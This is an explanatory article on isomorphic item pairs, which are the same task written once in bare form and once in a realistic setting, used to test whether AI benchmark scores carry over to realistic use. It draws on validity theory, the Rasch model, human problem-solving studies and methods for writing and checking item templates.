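# Isomorphic item pairs as a test of whether AI benchmark scores carry over to realistic settings

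## What isomorphic item pairs are and what they are meant to show

An isomorphic item pair is one test task written twice, once without context and once inside a realistic setting, so that both versions need the same solution steps. Since the 1970s, psychologists and education researchers have studied problems that share a structure but differ in their story. AI researchers now use such pairs to find out whether high test scores carry over to more realistic settings.

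Here is a small pair. The decontextualised version is an equation:

> Solve for t: 45t + 30 = 165.

The contextual version puts the same calculation inside a delivery schedule:

> At 9:00 a van is 30 km from its depot, driving away from it at a steady 45 km per hour. The next customer lives on the same road, 165 km from the depot. How many hours after 9:00 does the van reach the customer?

Either way, the respondent subtracts 30 from 165, divides by 45 and answers 3. The van, the road, the clock and the kilometres are surface context, meaning the setting, objects, names and wording around a task, which should not change how one solves it. Each version is an item, a single question or task with a rule for marking it. The difference in performance between the two versions is the context effect. A benchmark is a fixed set of items plus a scoring method, which developers and researchers use to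 compare AI models.

This pair is arguably not fully isomorphic, because a respondent who is given the van problem has to write the equation before solving it. *Examining the Role of Context in Statistical Literacy Outcomes* (Phadke, Beckman and Lock Morgan, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which isomorphic items share their concept, phrasing and wrong answer options, and differ only in context. A bare equation could hardly have a partner under that definition. The looser definition is the useful one for AI benchmarks, but it leaves a dispute about whether turning prose into mathematics is part of the task or only part of how it is presented.

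### From a benchmark score to a realistic setting

When a model does well on bare benchmark items, people infer that it will also do well on the same task in a realistic setting. A delivery firm makes this inference if it reads about a model's near-perfect algebra scores and lets the model estimate arrival times. The inference relies on transfer, which the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines as the ability to extend learning from one context to new ones.

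Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, distinguishes two generalisations that people make from a benchmark score. If a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, one can expect a similar rate on further questions of the same kind, and a longer benchmark makes that estimate more precise. People also treat the score as evidence about a construct, meaning the ability or tendency the test is meant to measure. This second generalisation is harder to justify because it extends to other wordings, other task formats and the conditions of actual use, and adding more questions of the same kind does not support it.

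Some of these inferences need more evidence than others. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is fairly safe to conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert takes much more evidence, because that claim goes much further beyond what was measured. An isomorphic pair tests a narrow inference, from a task to the same task in another setting, but broader claims depend on it. Nobody should let a model plan delivery routes if it solves an equation but fails the same problem when it is about a van, and a model that solves both may still plan routes badly.

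Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. As the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), it is a property of the interpretation, not the test. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct the test is meant to measure. In Messick's account, heavy reading demands make a test of subject knowledge too hard for poor readers, while stray clues or familiar material make it too easy for others. He thought the problem was especially serious for tasks with rich context. The three sentences of the van problem might trip up a respondent who is good at algebra, and the words "km per hour" might prompt the right operation in someone who could not solve the problem in symbols alone.

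Whether the van's story is a nuisance depends on the claim being made, however. Messick grants that if a job requires reading as well as subject knowledge, reading is relevant to predicting who will do it well. So a model's failure on the story is weak evidence that it cannot solve linear equations, but fairly good evidence that it will not be much help to a dispatcher.

### Why the task has to stay the same

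Comparing a model's scores on existing benchmarks of equations and logistics problems takes less work than building isomorphic pairs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the realistic setting. Suppose a model gets 92% on the equations and 61% on the logistics problems. The realistic setting might account for the gap, but so might harder arithmetic, longer solutions, a stricter marking scheme, or the presence of the equations in the model's training data.

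The comparison is still flawed when it covers many models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks rank the models alike. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks' rankings correlate from whether the benchmarks share a concept and whether they share a score format (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response marked by another language model). Shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they coded format only as marked by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the contribution of shared concept disappeared. They also found that one underlying ability predicted models' answers on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks about as well as two separate abilities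 did.

The labels in that study are broad, and two benchmarks labeled "reasoning" may have little in common, so loose matching partly explains the weak result for shared concept. But benchmarks that different people built for different purposes can only be matched loosely. Rankings also can't reveal a uniform drop in scores. If every model lost exactly 20 points in a realistic setting, the two rankings would still correlate perfectly.

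Holding the task fixed rules out most other explanations for a difference in results. The equation and the van question have the same numbers, answer and marking rule, so harder arithmetic can't be the reason a model gets one right and the other wrong. The difference could still be due to chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so one pair proves little and researchers use many.

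Physics teachers have used the design with students. In *A Detailed Analysis of Isomorphic Problems*, Zavala and Barniol gave vector problems to 330 students finishing a mechanics course. In one set, students multiplied a vector by a negative number, once with no context and once with the vector as a velocity. Doing one version may change how a student does the other, so they also analysed the effect of order. It is easier to give both versions to an AI model, because a model that starts each item in a fresh session has no memory of the other item.

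In *From Abstract to Contextual*, a recent AI example, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from mathematics benchmarks, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. In one original problem, the solver counts the ordered triples of positive integers no larger than 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷, then reports the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. In the contextual version, the integers become the settings of three components in a "smart energy system", with values up to 729 and a sum of cubes divisible by 2,187.

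The mathematics is the same, since 3⁶ is 729 and 3⁷ is 2,187. But the exponents in the original strongly hint at how to solve the problem, and the story leaves them out. Test designers call a feature a radical if they expect it to change an item's difficulty, and an incidental if they expect it not to. Writing 729 instead of 3⁶ looks like an incidental, but it may well change the difficulty. A drop in accuracy on this pair could therefore come from the energy system or from the missing exponents.

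Cao and colleagues also wrote a harder variant about three drones in which the solver must first work out the limits from clues (250 steps are allowed, 2,000 are not, and the limit is a power of 3). That adds steps to the solution, so the drone problem and the original are not an isomorphic pair in the sense used here.

### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch model

Percentage-point drops can be a misleading measure of a context effect. One model's fall from 98% to 95% looks much smaller than another's fall from 73% to 50%, but the setting may have made the task harder by the same amount for both.

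Test theory handles this by placing respondents and items on one scale. Ability is a number for how well a respondent does on the construct, and difficulty is a number for how hard an item is. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, gives the chance P of a correct answer from the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. If a model has ability 2 and the equation has difficulty 1, then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The odds of success are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, here 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which matches ability minus difficulty. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer always equal this difference, and they are measured in logits. The zero point of the scale is a convention, so only differences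 are meaningful.

Now suppose the delivery setting adds one logit, which raises the van item's difficulty to 2. The probability that the model with ability 2 answers correctly falls from 0.73 to 0.50, a loss of 23 percentage points. For a stronger model with ability 5, it falls from 0.98 to 0.95, a loss of 3 points. On a chart of raw scores, realistic settings would appear to affect the weaker model far more, although the added difficulty is the same for both.

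The algebra also shows why it helps to give both versions to the same respondent. The log-odds on the equation are ability minus the equation's difficulty, and the log-odds on the van problem are ability minus the van problem's difficulty. Subtracting one from the other cancels ability and leaves only the difference in difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, derives the corresponding result for two AI models answering the same item, where the item's difficulty cancels and only the difference in their abilities remains. Both cancellations require the Rasch model to fit. In particular, a single ability number has to work for both kinds of item, which it won't if some models are strong at algebra and weak at reading schedules. Psychometricians check this requirement as part of measurement invariance.

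Researchers can estimate an AI model's chance of answering an item correctly by giving it the same item many times. If the model is right on 73 of 100 attempts, its chance of success is about 0.73 and its log-odds are about 1. A student usually answers an item only once, so researchers can't observe the student's chance of success directly.

The method needs items of suitable difficulty, because a model that never solves the bare version cannot do worse on the contextual one. *RealSWE* (2026) turns coding tasks from two established benchmarks into realistic user requests. It also examined another benchmark, DeepSWE, but only 19 of its 113 tasks were candidates. The strongest of four models solved none of those 19 even from the original problem statements, so no drop could be measured.

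### Three questions to keep apart

People can easily overinterpret a pair result, mostly because they confuse three questions: whether the two versions are equivalent, whether performance differs between them, and whether performance on either one predicts performance in real use.

Evidence that the two versions are equivalent has to come from something other than the scores of the AI models under test, such as experts who work through both solutions or people who find the two versions equally hard. If equivalence meant that the versions were equally hard for the models, any context effect would prove that the pair was faulty, and no pair could show that a realistic setting matters.

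Small wording errors in the rewritten problem can change its correct answer. In the competition problem that Cao and colleagues rewrote, the integers may equal 3⁶, but in their drone variant the step counts "must remain below" that limit. Taken literally, this excludes 12,313 triples that satisfy the original conditions and changes the correct answer from 735 to 422, so a model that reads the drone problem carefully would be marked wrong. An AI model drafted these stories and human experts reviewed them, but the error still reached the published example.

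Phadke and colleagues caution that a rewritten item can keep the structure of the original without calling for the same thinking. In their own study, they rewrote 31 of the 37 items in a test of statistical literacy around the COVID-19 pandemic, then randomly assigned students to the old test or the new one. The two tests had almost the same internal consistency, and each seemed to measure a single ability. But the 638 students who took the original averaged 19.31 points, while the 615 who took the pandemic version averaged 18.38, a small difference that was probably not due to chance. They concluded that the two tests work comparably as measuring instruments, but that students score lower on the new one.

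Most of the original items already had some setting, so the study mainly compares one context with another. Only one original item had no setting. It showed a graph of unnamed measurements, and the new version showed a graph of how many days reviewers took to review papers for ecology journals. The share of correct answers fell from 42.8% to 24.6%. The new graph was also skewed in the opposite direction, so it is unclear how much of the drop the added setting caused.

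Neither equivalence nor a measured context effect shows how a model will perform in real use. Suppose a model answers 95% of the equation items and 94% of the van items correctly. The context effect is negligible, but the dispatcher still doesn't know how well the model will perform when an address is missing or two drivers swap routes. The van item is only partly realistic, because it has one right answer and supplies exactly the numbers needed to find it. A large context effect would not make the van item a good predictor either. To find out whether either version predicts anything, the scores have to be compared with a criterion, an outcome outside the test, such as how closely the model's estimates matched the vans' actual arrival times.

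## What happens to people when only the context of a problem changes

Long before anyone looked for context effects in AI models, psychologists found some very large ones in people. Many of them used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 1970s John Hayes and Herbert Simon retold the three-disk puzzle as stories about three monsters holding three globes. In the Monster Move problems the monsters pass globes to each other, and in the Monster Change problems they change the sizes of the globes they hold. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, list the rules of both, which match the original as follows:

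| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move. | A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger. | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's globe can change. |
| No disk may go on top of a smaller one. | No globe may go to a monster who holds a larger one. | No globe may change to the size of a larger monster's globe. |

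The size order is reversed, so the largest globe or monster behaves like the smallest disk. Every arrangement and legal move in one puzzle has a counterpart in the other two, so getting between corresponding positions takes the same number of moves in all three.

People took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move, although the two puzzles have the same structure. In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions. The original puzzle, with disks and pegs, was the easiest and took less than 2 minutes. The hardest version took roughly 29 minutes, 16 times as long.

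Kotovsky and his colleagues attribute the gap to how much a solver has to keep in mind. To check whether a monster may pass on a globe, the solver compares two globes held by the same monster. To check whether another monster may receive it, the solver compares globes in two different places and has to remember one of them. In Monster Change, the solver must also imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. When the researchers showed people single moves and asked whether they were legal, people took longer to answer when they had to imagine more items.

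But slower moves explain only part of the increase from 2 minutes to 29. Most of the extra time went on moves that achieved nothing. People typically wandered for a long while, ended up as far from the goal as they had started, and then solved the puzzle in a quick run of moves in the last minute or so. That last run was about equally fast in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick think that people cannot plan even two moves ahead until they know the rules well enough to apply them without effort. Their computer model of a solver has about five slots in working memory. At first, remembering a single rule takes up three or four slots in Monster Move and four or five in Monster Change, which leaves almost no room for a plan.

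Physical objects can reduce how much people have to remember. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, point out that nobody has to memorise the rule about moving only the top disk, because the disks above a lower one block it. How people enter their answers matters too. *Thinking With a Mouse* describes an experiment in which people who manipulated a Monster Change problem directly on a screen solved it in half the time of those who used pencil and paper.

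The ratio of 16 to 1 is a poor guide to the effect of a realistic setting alone, because the slow versions changed the action and removed the helpful objects as well as changing the story. Swapping only the characters seems to do very little. When researchers replaced the missionaries and cannibals in another classic puzzle, about crossing a river, with elves and men, they found no measurable change in solution times or in the moves people made. The memory explanation also may not apply to language models, since a model can refer back to the rules in its prompt throughout.

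People also fail to notice that two versions are the same puzzle, or at least don't benefit from it right away. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had practised a Move problem did no better on their first attempt at a Change problem, and the benefit showed only by the third attempt.

### Physics students and friction

School and university problems are closer than puzzles to the items in AI benchmarks. For *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part II*, Singh (2016) gave pairs of isomorphic multiple-choice mechanics questions to students in nine university courses. Singh calls two questions isomorphic if they require the same physics principle, even if the solution steps differ. Some students answered both questions in a pair, one right after the other, and some answered only one. Nobody told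 them the questions were related.

One context was often much easier than the other. For example, a question about a spinning ice skater and one about a collapsing star both require conservation of angular momentum. Of the students given only the skater question, 53% answered correctly, compared with 23% of those given only the star question. Instructors helped choose which questions their classes received, so differences between the classes may account for some of the gap.

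The same 479 students answered both questions in a pair about a car at rest on a slope, so that doubt does not apply here. In one version tension holds the car in place, and in the other static friction does. The car's weight and the push of the slope are the same in both, so the tension and the friction must be equal. But 72% of the students got the tension right and only 28% got the friction right. About 40% gave 11,700 newtons for the friction, which is the maximum possible before the car slides. In interviews, students said that friction has its own formula and so needs a different method.

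The friction question requires knowledge that the tension question does not, namely that static friction is only as large as is needed to prevent sliding. Many students also treat friction as a separate topic, with a formula they have learned to use whether or not it applies, while a physicist treats it as just another force that balances the weight. Friction is therefore a radical in this pair, and it would be a mistake to write the pair as if it were an incidental. The students' failure is mostly a failure to understand friction, and does not show that they cannot balance forces in a new setting.

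Singh also found that students sometimes carried a solution from one question to its partner. The share of correct answers to the star question rose from 23% to 52% when the skater question came first. On a question about rain falling into a moving cart, it rose from 53% to 71% when students had just calculated what happens when Batman drops into a moving boat. On the friction question, it rose only from 20% when the question was given alone to 28% when it followed the tension question and two questions about force diagrams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

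When people answer both versions of a pair, answering the first can affect their results on the second a lot or hardly at all.

### When a story makes algebra easier

Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, report that putting simple algebra problems into stories did not make them harder for beginners. Most of the 67 high school teachers they had surveyed predicted that stories would make algebra problems harder, as did most of 35 researchers in mathematics education.

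In one of their problems, a waiter named Ted earns $81.90 in a six-hour day, including $66 in tips, and students had to find his hourly wage. The matching equation, 6x + 66 = 81.90, has the same form as the van equation, 45t + 30 = 165. Students learning algebra solved story problems like this one more often than the matching equations.

Part of the reason is that students did not turn the story into an equation. Many worked backwards, subtracting the tips from the total and then dividing by the hours. Others guessed a wage and checked it. The story also prevented a common mistake. Students given the equation often added 6 and 66, but nobody given the story added six hours to 66 dollars.

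A third version of each problem tested whether the familiar setting explained this difference. It described the calculation in words, with no waiter and no money (some number, multiplied by 6 and increased by 66, gives 81.9). Students should have done better on the story than on this version if the setting helped, and better on both verbal versions than on the equation if the trouble lay in reading algebraic symbols. From the results, Koedinger and Nathan concluded that the symbols were the main problem. A pair containing only the story and the equation could not have separated the two explanations, and neither can the van pair.

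Education Week (2014) reported that in research by Nathan and colleagues, 91% of students could solve a problem in words or as a story, and 62% could solve it as an equation. More than a third could solve only the verbal form and 7% could solve only the equation, so one version can be much easier on average but still harder for some people.

The advantage also depends on the problem. Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, tested college students on simple problems like Ted's and on harder ones in which the unknown appears twice. Students did better with stories on the simple problems and better with equations on the harder ones. In one harder problem, Roseanne pays $38.24 for jeans after a 15% discount, and the student has to find the original price. Working backwards fails because the discount is a percentage of the unknown price.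 The equation, x − 0.15x = 38.24, is easy for someone who knows how to combine the two terms.

A story can make a problem much harder for younger children. In a 1988 study by Cummins and colleagues, every first grader could work out 6 − 2, but only 27% could say how many fewer marbles John has than Mary if he has 2 and she has 6. The wording of the question seems to matter more than the objects in it. In a 1983 study by Hudson, nursery school children saw a picture of five birds and three worms. Only 17% could say how many more birds than worms there were, but 83% could say how many birds would go without a worm. A test designer who compared just one of these questions with a bare subtraction could report a large context effect or a small one, depending on which question they chose, even though both are about birds and worms.

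### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

In the studies above, researchers mostly asked which version was easier overall. Research on arithmetic in street markets suggests that the answer may depend on who is solving the problem. An early example is a 1985 study by Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann of five children, aged 11 on average, who worked as street vendors in Brazil and calculated skilfully on the job. The sample is too small to settle much, but the finding has been influential.

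Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied this question with more than 1,400 working children in Kolkata and Delhi. Researchers posed as customers and asked for unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15, so that the child could not rely on a remembered price. The child had to work out 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give change from a 200-rupee note. If the child made a mistake, the buyer asked the child to check the sum. Afterwards the researchers said who they were and gave the child other problems, including imaginary sales and school arithmetic.

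In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children got each transaction right by the second try. On imaginary sales of unfamiliar goods, the average fell to 52%. Only 32% could solve a written division problem of the kind taught in fourth grade. Just 3% could solve a similar problem when they heard it, so reading was not the obstacle.

In Delhi, the researchers repeated the study with 400 working children and added 200 pupils of about the same age from nearby schools. Almost none of the pupils had ever handled a sale. They sold plastic goods for plastic money in a pretend market in their classroom.

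| Share correct in Delhi | Working children | School children |
|---|---|---|
| Three market transactions (real or pretend) | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% |
| Imaginary sales, average of five | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

The first and last rows seem to show a complete reversal, with each group doing better in its own setting. Weak motivation does not seem to explain the working children's poor results in school arithmetic, since offering a random half of them 10 rupees for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

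But these tasks are not isomorphic pairs, because a sale takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, while the hardest school exercise is a long division with a remainder. The researchers also allowed for shopkeepers' rounding by accepting anything from 30 to 40 rupees in certain steps if the exact price was 35.5, but they made no such allowance in the written exercises. The pupils sold goods in a pretend shop, and Banerjee and colleagues concede that the game may have excited or confused them. The pupils had unlimited time and could use paper, which about two thirds of them did, whereas no working child wrote anything down during a real sale. Paper and time should have helped the pupils, so the gap between them and the working children on market problems might have been wider under equal conditions.

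The imaginary sales are an important exception. Both groups got the same problems about market goods and prices, and the school children did better. So the school children could handle prices and kilograms, at least when they had paper. In a later round of the study, the children had no paper. The researchers asked how much money a boy called Vishal has left from 200 rupees after buying 450 g of peas at 100 rupees a kilogram and 200 g of tomatoes at 90 rupees a kilogram. On their first try, 36% of working children gave the right answer (137 rupees), compared with 1% of school children. In a new pretend market with no paper and a four-minute limit, only 10% of the school children gave the correct change.

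The two groups calculated differently. Many working children split or rounded numbers, such as by turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus another 43. Many school children wrote out 24 × 8 as a column of eight 24s or counted with tally marks. The working children also switched methods as the problems became less like selling at their stalls. For an imaginary sale of their own goods, 4% used paper, compared with 58% for arithmetic with no setting. The researchers think the bare format led these children to use school procedures they had never mastered. Encouragement and hints did not fix this. People may therefore use different steps on the two versions of an isomorphic pair, even though the same steps would solve both.

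The later round came closest to using true pairs. The researchers read out addition and multiplication problems in two forms with the same numbers. A bare problem might be 8 × 23, and its partner the price of eight carrots at 23 rupees each. Working children got 64% of the bare problems right and 72% of those with a setting. School children did better on the bare problems, getting 78% right compared with 73% of those with a setting.

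These effects are far smaller than the differences between the market and the written test, and the second effect is less certain than the first. School children still scored higher than working children, but their lead shrank from 14 points to 1. This comparison is rough because the groups took separate surveys. The setting affected the two groups in opposite directions, making the problems about 0.4 logits (log-odds units) easier for working children and 0.3 logits harder for school children.

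The Rasch model does not allow a setting to help some people and hurt others, because it assumes that a setting shifts the log-odds of a correct answer equally for everybody. If a formal test shows that such opposite effects are more than chance, the two versions draw on partly different skills. Suppose a firm is choosing an AI model for delivery problems. If the delivery setting lowers every model's log-odds by one logit, the firm can still pick the best model from a list of algebra scores. But if the setting helps some models and hurts others, the model with the highest algebra score may be the wrong one to buy.

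## Writing a pair: what stays fixed and what may change

Some comparisons in the previous section, such as the one between market sales and school exercises in Delhi, changed more than the setting. To avoid this, the writer of a pair has to decide beforehand which features of the task will stay fixed. Educational testing has a method for this, developed mainly to save money. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites estimates that a computerised exam may need a stock of 2,000 questions and that writing each one by hand costs $1,500 to $2,500. Testing organisations therefore want to turn one good question into many that are equally hard.

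### Templates

Irvine, Dunn and Anderson (1990), in *Towards a theory of algorithm-determined cognitive test construction*, used a computer program to write intelligence tests for army recruits, starting from a theory of what limits people's performance on each task. The program tightly controlled the features they named radicals and varied the others, which Irvine later named incidentals, at random.

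A school problem in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) shows the difference. Ann pays $1,525 to plant a square lawn at $45 per square metre, and the student has to find the length of one side. The payment and the price are incidentals, because changing them leaves the problem about as hard. But the shape is a radical, because a student given a circular lawn has to find a radius, which takes a different formula.

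A writer who calls a feature an incidental is predicting that it won't affect difficulty, and that prediction can be wrong. In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) expected the settings of their picture-based mathematics items to be incidentals, but the settings did affect difficulty, mostly in the early grades. In an isomorphic pair, the writer treats the setting as an incidental, changing it and keeping everything else fixed. The results show whether the setting is an incidental for the AI models tested.

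Test developers call a template with slots an item model, and all the items it generates an item family. Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, wrote item models for the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test. In one of the original questions, 1 centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres, and two cities are 2,000 kilometres apart. The test-taker decides whether the distance between them on the map is more or less than 60 centimetres. The item model has slots for the units (centimetres and kilometres, or inches and miles), the scale (30, 60 or 90) and the real distance (2,000 or 4,000). The comparison length is the real distance divided by the scale, rounded down to a multiple of ten. This gives a family of 12 items, and in all of them the distance on the map is slightly greater than the comparison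 length.

Gierl and Lai divide the work into three steps:

1. A specialist takes a good existing question, the parent item, and marks the parts that can vary.
2. Specialists list what may go into each slot and which entries belong together.
3. A computer produces every permitted combination.

The parent item is a question for doctors about a man who finds a lump in his groin after lifting a piano. The item model has seven slots, including the patient's age, the place of the lump and the white blood cell count. Filling the slots freely would give 16,384 combinations, some medically absurd, so the model needs constraints. For example, a strangulated hernia should come with redness and a raised white cell count. With such constraints, the software produced 256 items.

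Ideally, a theory of what makes items hard would guide the choice of slots. Bejar (1996), in *Generative Response Modeling*, wanted developers to predict an item's difficulty from the knowledge and mental processes needed to answer it. This has worked for narrow tasks such as mentally rotating shapes, but Gierl and colleagues point out that few such theories exist. Developers usually copy an item that already works and rely on experience to judge which changes are harmless.

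Making new questions by altering old ones works fairly well. In *Developing Item Variants*, Wendt, Kao and colleagues (2009) made 341 variants of 72 nursing exam questions. They kept the sentence structure, length and grammar, and replaced the right answer, a wrong option or a detail in the question. In trials, 84% of the variants met the exam's statistical standards, compared with about 60% of newly written questions. But nearly a quarter of the variants differed significantly in difficulty from their originals, and without a theory of difficulty it is hard to predict which ones will.

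People who write pairs for AI models mostly have to copy too, because existing theories of difficulty are about people. Sonnleitner and colleagues suggest a compromise they call proto-theories, in which developers collect separate findings about what makes a task harder and treat each one as a hypothesis to test. A similar list for language models could start with text length.

### One pair, step by step

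Suppose the decontextualised version is this:

> Work out (6 × 750) ÷ 300.

The writer first lists what must stay fixed. The givens are 6, 750 and 300. The operations are multiplication and then division, the answer is 15, and the only knowledge needed is arithmetic.

Next, each element needs a counterpart in the setting. Cao and colleagues had a language model do this before it wrote any story. It first matched each mathematical element to an object (a variable x might become a number of barrels of oil), and then set rules for how the objects interact. The rules are easy to neglect, but they determine which operations the solver needs. Here is a first draft about a delivery firm:

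> A firm has 6 vans that can each carry 750 kg. How many 300 kg crates can the vans carry in one trip?

The correct answer to this draft is 12, not 15, because a van can take only two of these crates and a crate can't be split between vans. The setting has added a constraint that the bare version does not have. Someone who already expects 15 may not notice, because the numbers in the two versions match.

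To catch such errors, someone who has not seen the bare version should read the story and write down the calculation it requires. For this draft, the reader would divide 750 by 300, round down to 2 and multiply by 6, which is not the original task. Cao and colleagues had their expert reviewers derive an abstract problem from each story in this way.

The draft fails for the same reason as a well-known school problem discussed in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025). Four 2.5-metre planks yield only eight 1-metre planks, although four 2.5-litre containers fill ten 1-litre bottles. When given problems that depend on such everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo took it into account in 47% of its answers and the newer o3 in 85%. A faulty pair like the one about crates could therefore lower the scores of the better models most, because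 they would answer 12 and be marked wrong.

The repair is to choose something that can be pooled:

> A haulage firm pumps 6 deliveries of diesel, 750 litres each, into an empty storage tank. Each of its lorries takes 300 litres to fill. How many empty lorries can the firm fill from the tank?

| Bare version | Failed draft | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Vans | Deliveries of diesel |
| 750 | Kilograms a van can carry | Litres in a delivery |
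| Multiply | Add up the vans' capacities (wrong, because a crate has to fit in one van) | Pump every delivery into one tank |
| 300 | Kilograms in a crate | Litres that fill a lorry |
| Divide | Divide the total by the weight of a crate | Fill lorries until the tank is empty |
| 15 | Crates (really 12) | Lorries |

Working back from the new story gives 6 × 750 = 4,500 litres, and 4,500 ÷ 300 = 15 lorries. The one remaining difference, as with the van equation, is that only the bare version shows the operations.

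Turning this pair into a template takes more care, because a hidden constraint may affect only some of the items the template generates. If each van could carry 900 kg, it would hold exactly three crates, and the faulty draft would give the right answer of 18. A reviewer who saw only that example might approve the whole template. The diesel story has a similar weakness. With five deliveries instead of six, the division gives 12.5, but the firm can fill only 12 lorries. The template could keep six deliveries and allow only multiples of 50 litres, which always gives a whole number. It could also build the rounding into both versions, as Gierl and colleagues do in the formula for a question about how many customers fit into a pizza restaurant.

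Reviewers sometimes miss what a setting implies. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, had language models draft physics problems, which physics teachers then checked. In one, a 250 kg boat moving at 3 metres per second coasts for 5 metres against a drag of 150 newtons. It then hits a net, which stretches 2 metres before stopping it, and the student has to find the net's stiffness. The drag continues while the net stretches, because the boat is still in the water, but the problem text leaves this out. Including that drag gives 37.5 newtons per metre, while forgetting it gives 187.5. The problem was among the hardest in its set for students.

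### Five degrees of change

The table shows five degrees of change from the bare version to the contextual one, using the equation 45t + 30 = 165 from the first section.

| Change | Example | Still isomorphic? |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed symbols | Solve for q: 45q + 30 = 165. | Yes |
| New story | A van 30 km from its depot drives on at 45 km per hour to a customer 165 km from the depot. How long does it take? | Yes |
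| New subject domain | A 165-volt supply, a 45-ohm resistor and a device that takes up 30 volts are connected in series. What is the current? | Only if the question supplies the physics |
| Conditions that must be worked out | The customer now lives 15 km beyond the midpoint of a 300 km road that starts at the depot. | No |
| Information that must be asked for | The question leaves out the van's speed. | No |

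Renaming variables is the safest change, because the mathematics stays the same as long as every new name is unique. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) even uses misleading names, such as "surfacearea" for a volume, in PutnamGAP, a set of university competition problems. Renaming adds no realistic setting, but it is a useful control. If a model already fails when t becomes q, the realistic setting may have little to do with its failure on the van problem.

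A new story keeps the pair isomorphic if the writer can work back from it to the bare task. The energy system story in ContextMATH, the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, makes this degree of change.

Changing the subject domain often means that the solver needs additional knowledge. The current in the example is 3 amperes, and the arithmetic is the same as for the van, but the solver also has to know that the voltages in the circuit add up to 165 and that the voltage across the resistor is 45 times the current. A model may fail only because it lacks this knowledge. The writer can restore the isomorphism by stating both facts in the question, though this makes the text longer.

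A pair stops being isomorphic when the solver has to work out a condition that the bare version states, because that adds steps, as in the drone problem in the first section. Before starting on the original van problem, the solver has to halve 300 and add 15. The harder versions in ContextMATH can add more demanding steps. Instead of being told that there are 25 indicator lights, the solver may be told that the lights form 300 different pairs, and has to solve n(n − 1)/2 = 300 to get 25. If a model does worse on such a version, the extra algebra may be the reason.

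When information is missing, even the right response changes. If the van problem doesn't give a speed, a good answer is to ask the dispatcher for it, so the test needs a second turn and a new marking rule. A realistic request for a software change, like those in *RealSWE*, belongs in this group if it leaves out something the programmer needs to know. Such items may well be closer to real work than anything else in the table, but they also test whether a model notices what is missing, so a drop in the score cannot be attributed to the setting alone.

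Some rewrites do not fit neatly into this order. Hao and colleagues also changed each problem's mathematical situation and answer while keeping the proof plan. In one case, a solid made of two cones became a single cone, and the best ratio of height to radius changed from a simple expression to the root of a cubic equation. The plan is the same, but its last step is harder, so the two problems are not isomorphic.

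### Minimal or rich context

The diesel story is a minimal context. It has three short sentences, and the solver needs every number in it. A richer version might be an email from the depot manager that also gives the price of diesel and mentions that one lorry is in the workshop. Real requests look more like this email, but it requires the solver to decide that the price is irrelevant, and the solver may reasonably wonder whether the lorry in the workshop counts.

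Rich contexts are also long, and length alone can lower scores. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which long, irrelevant descriptions reduced the accuracy on school problems of GPT-4o mini, a small model, from about 93% to about 80%. Someone who saw only the rich version of a pair might blame such a drop on the realistic setting.

Developers of tests for people have the same difficulty. Bejar and colleagues made no item models for questions based on tables and charts, partly because making the new versions credible would have taken a lot of work. Simple templates can produce items that look so alike that developers call them "clones" or "Franken-items", according to Gierl and Lai. A template that also varies the sentences produces more diverse items, but their difficulty is harder to predict.

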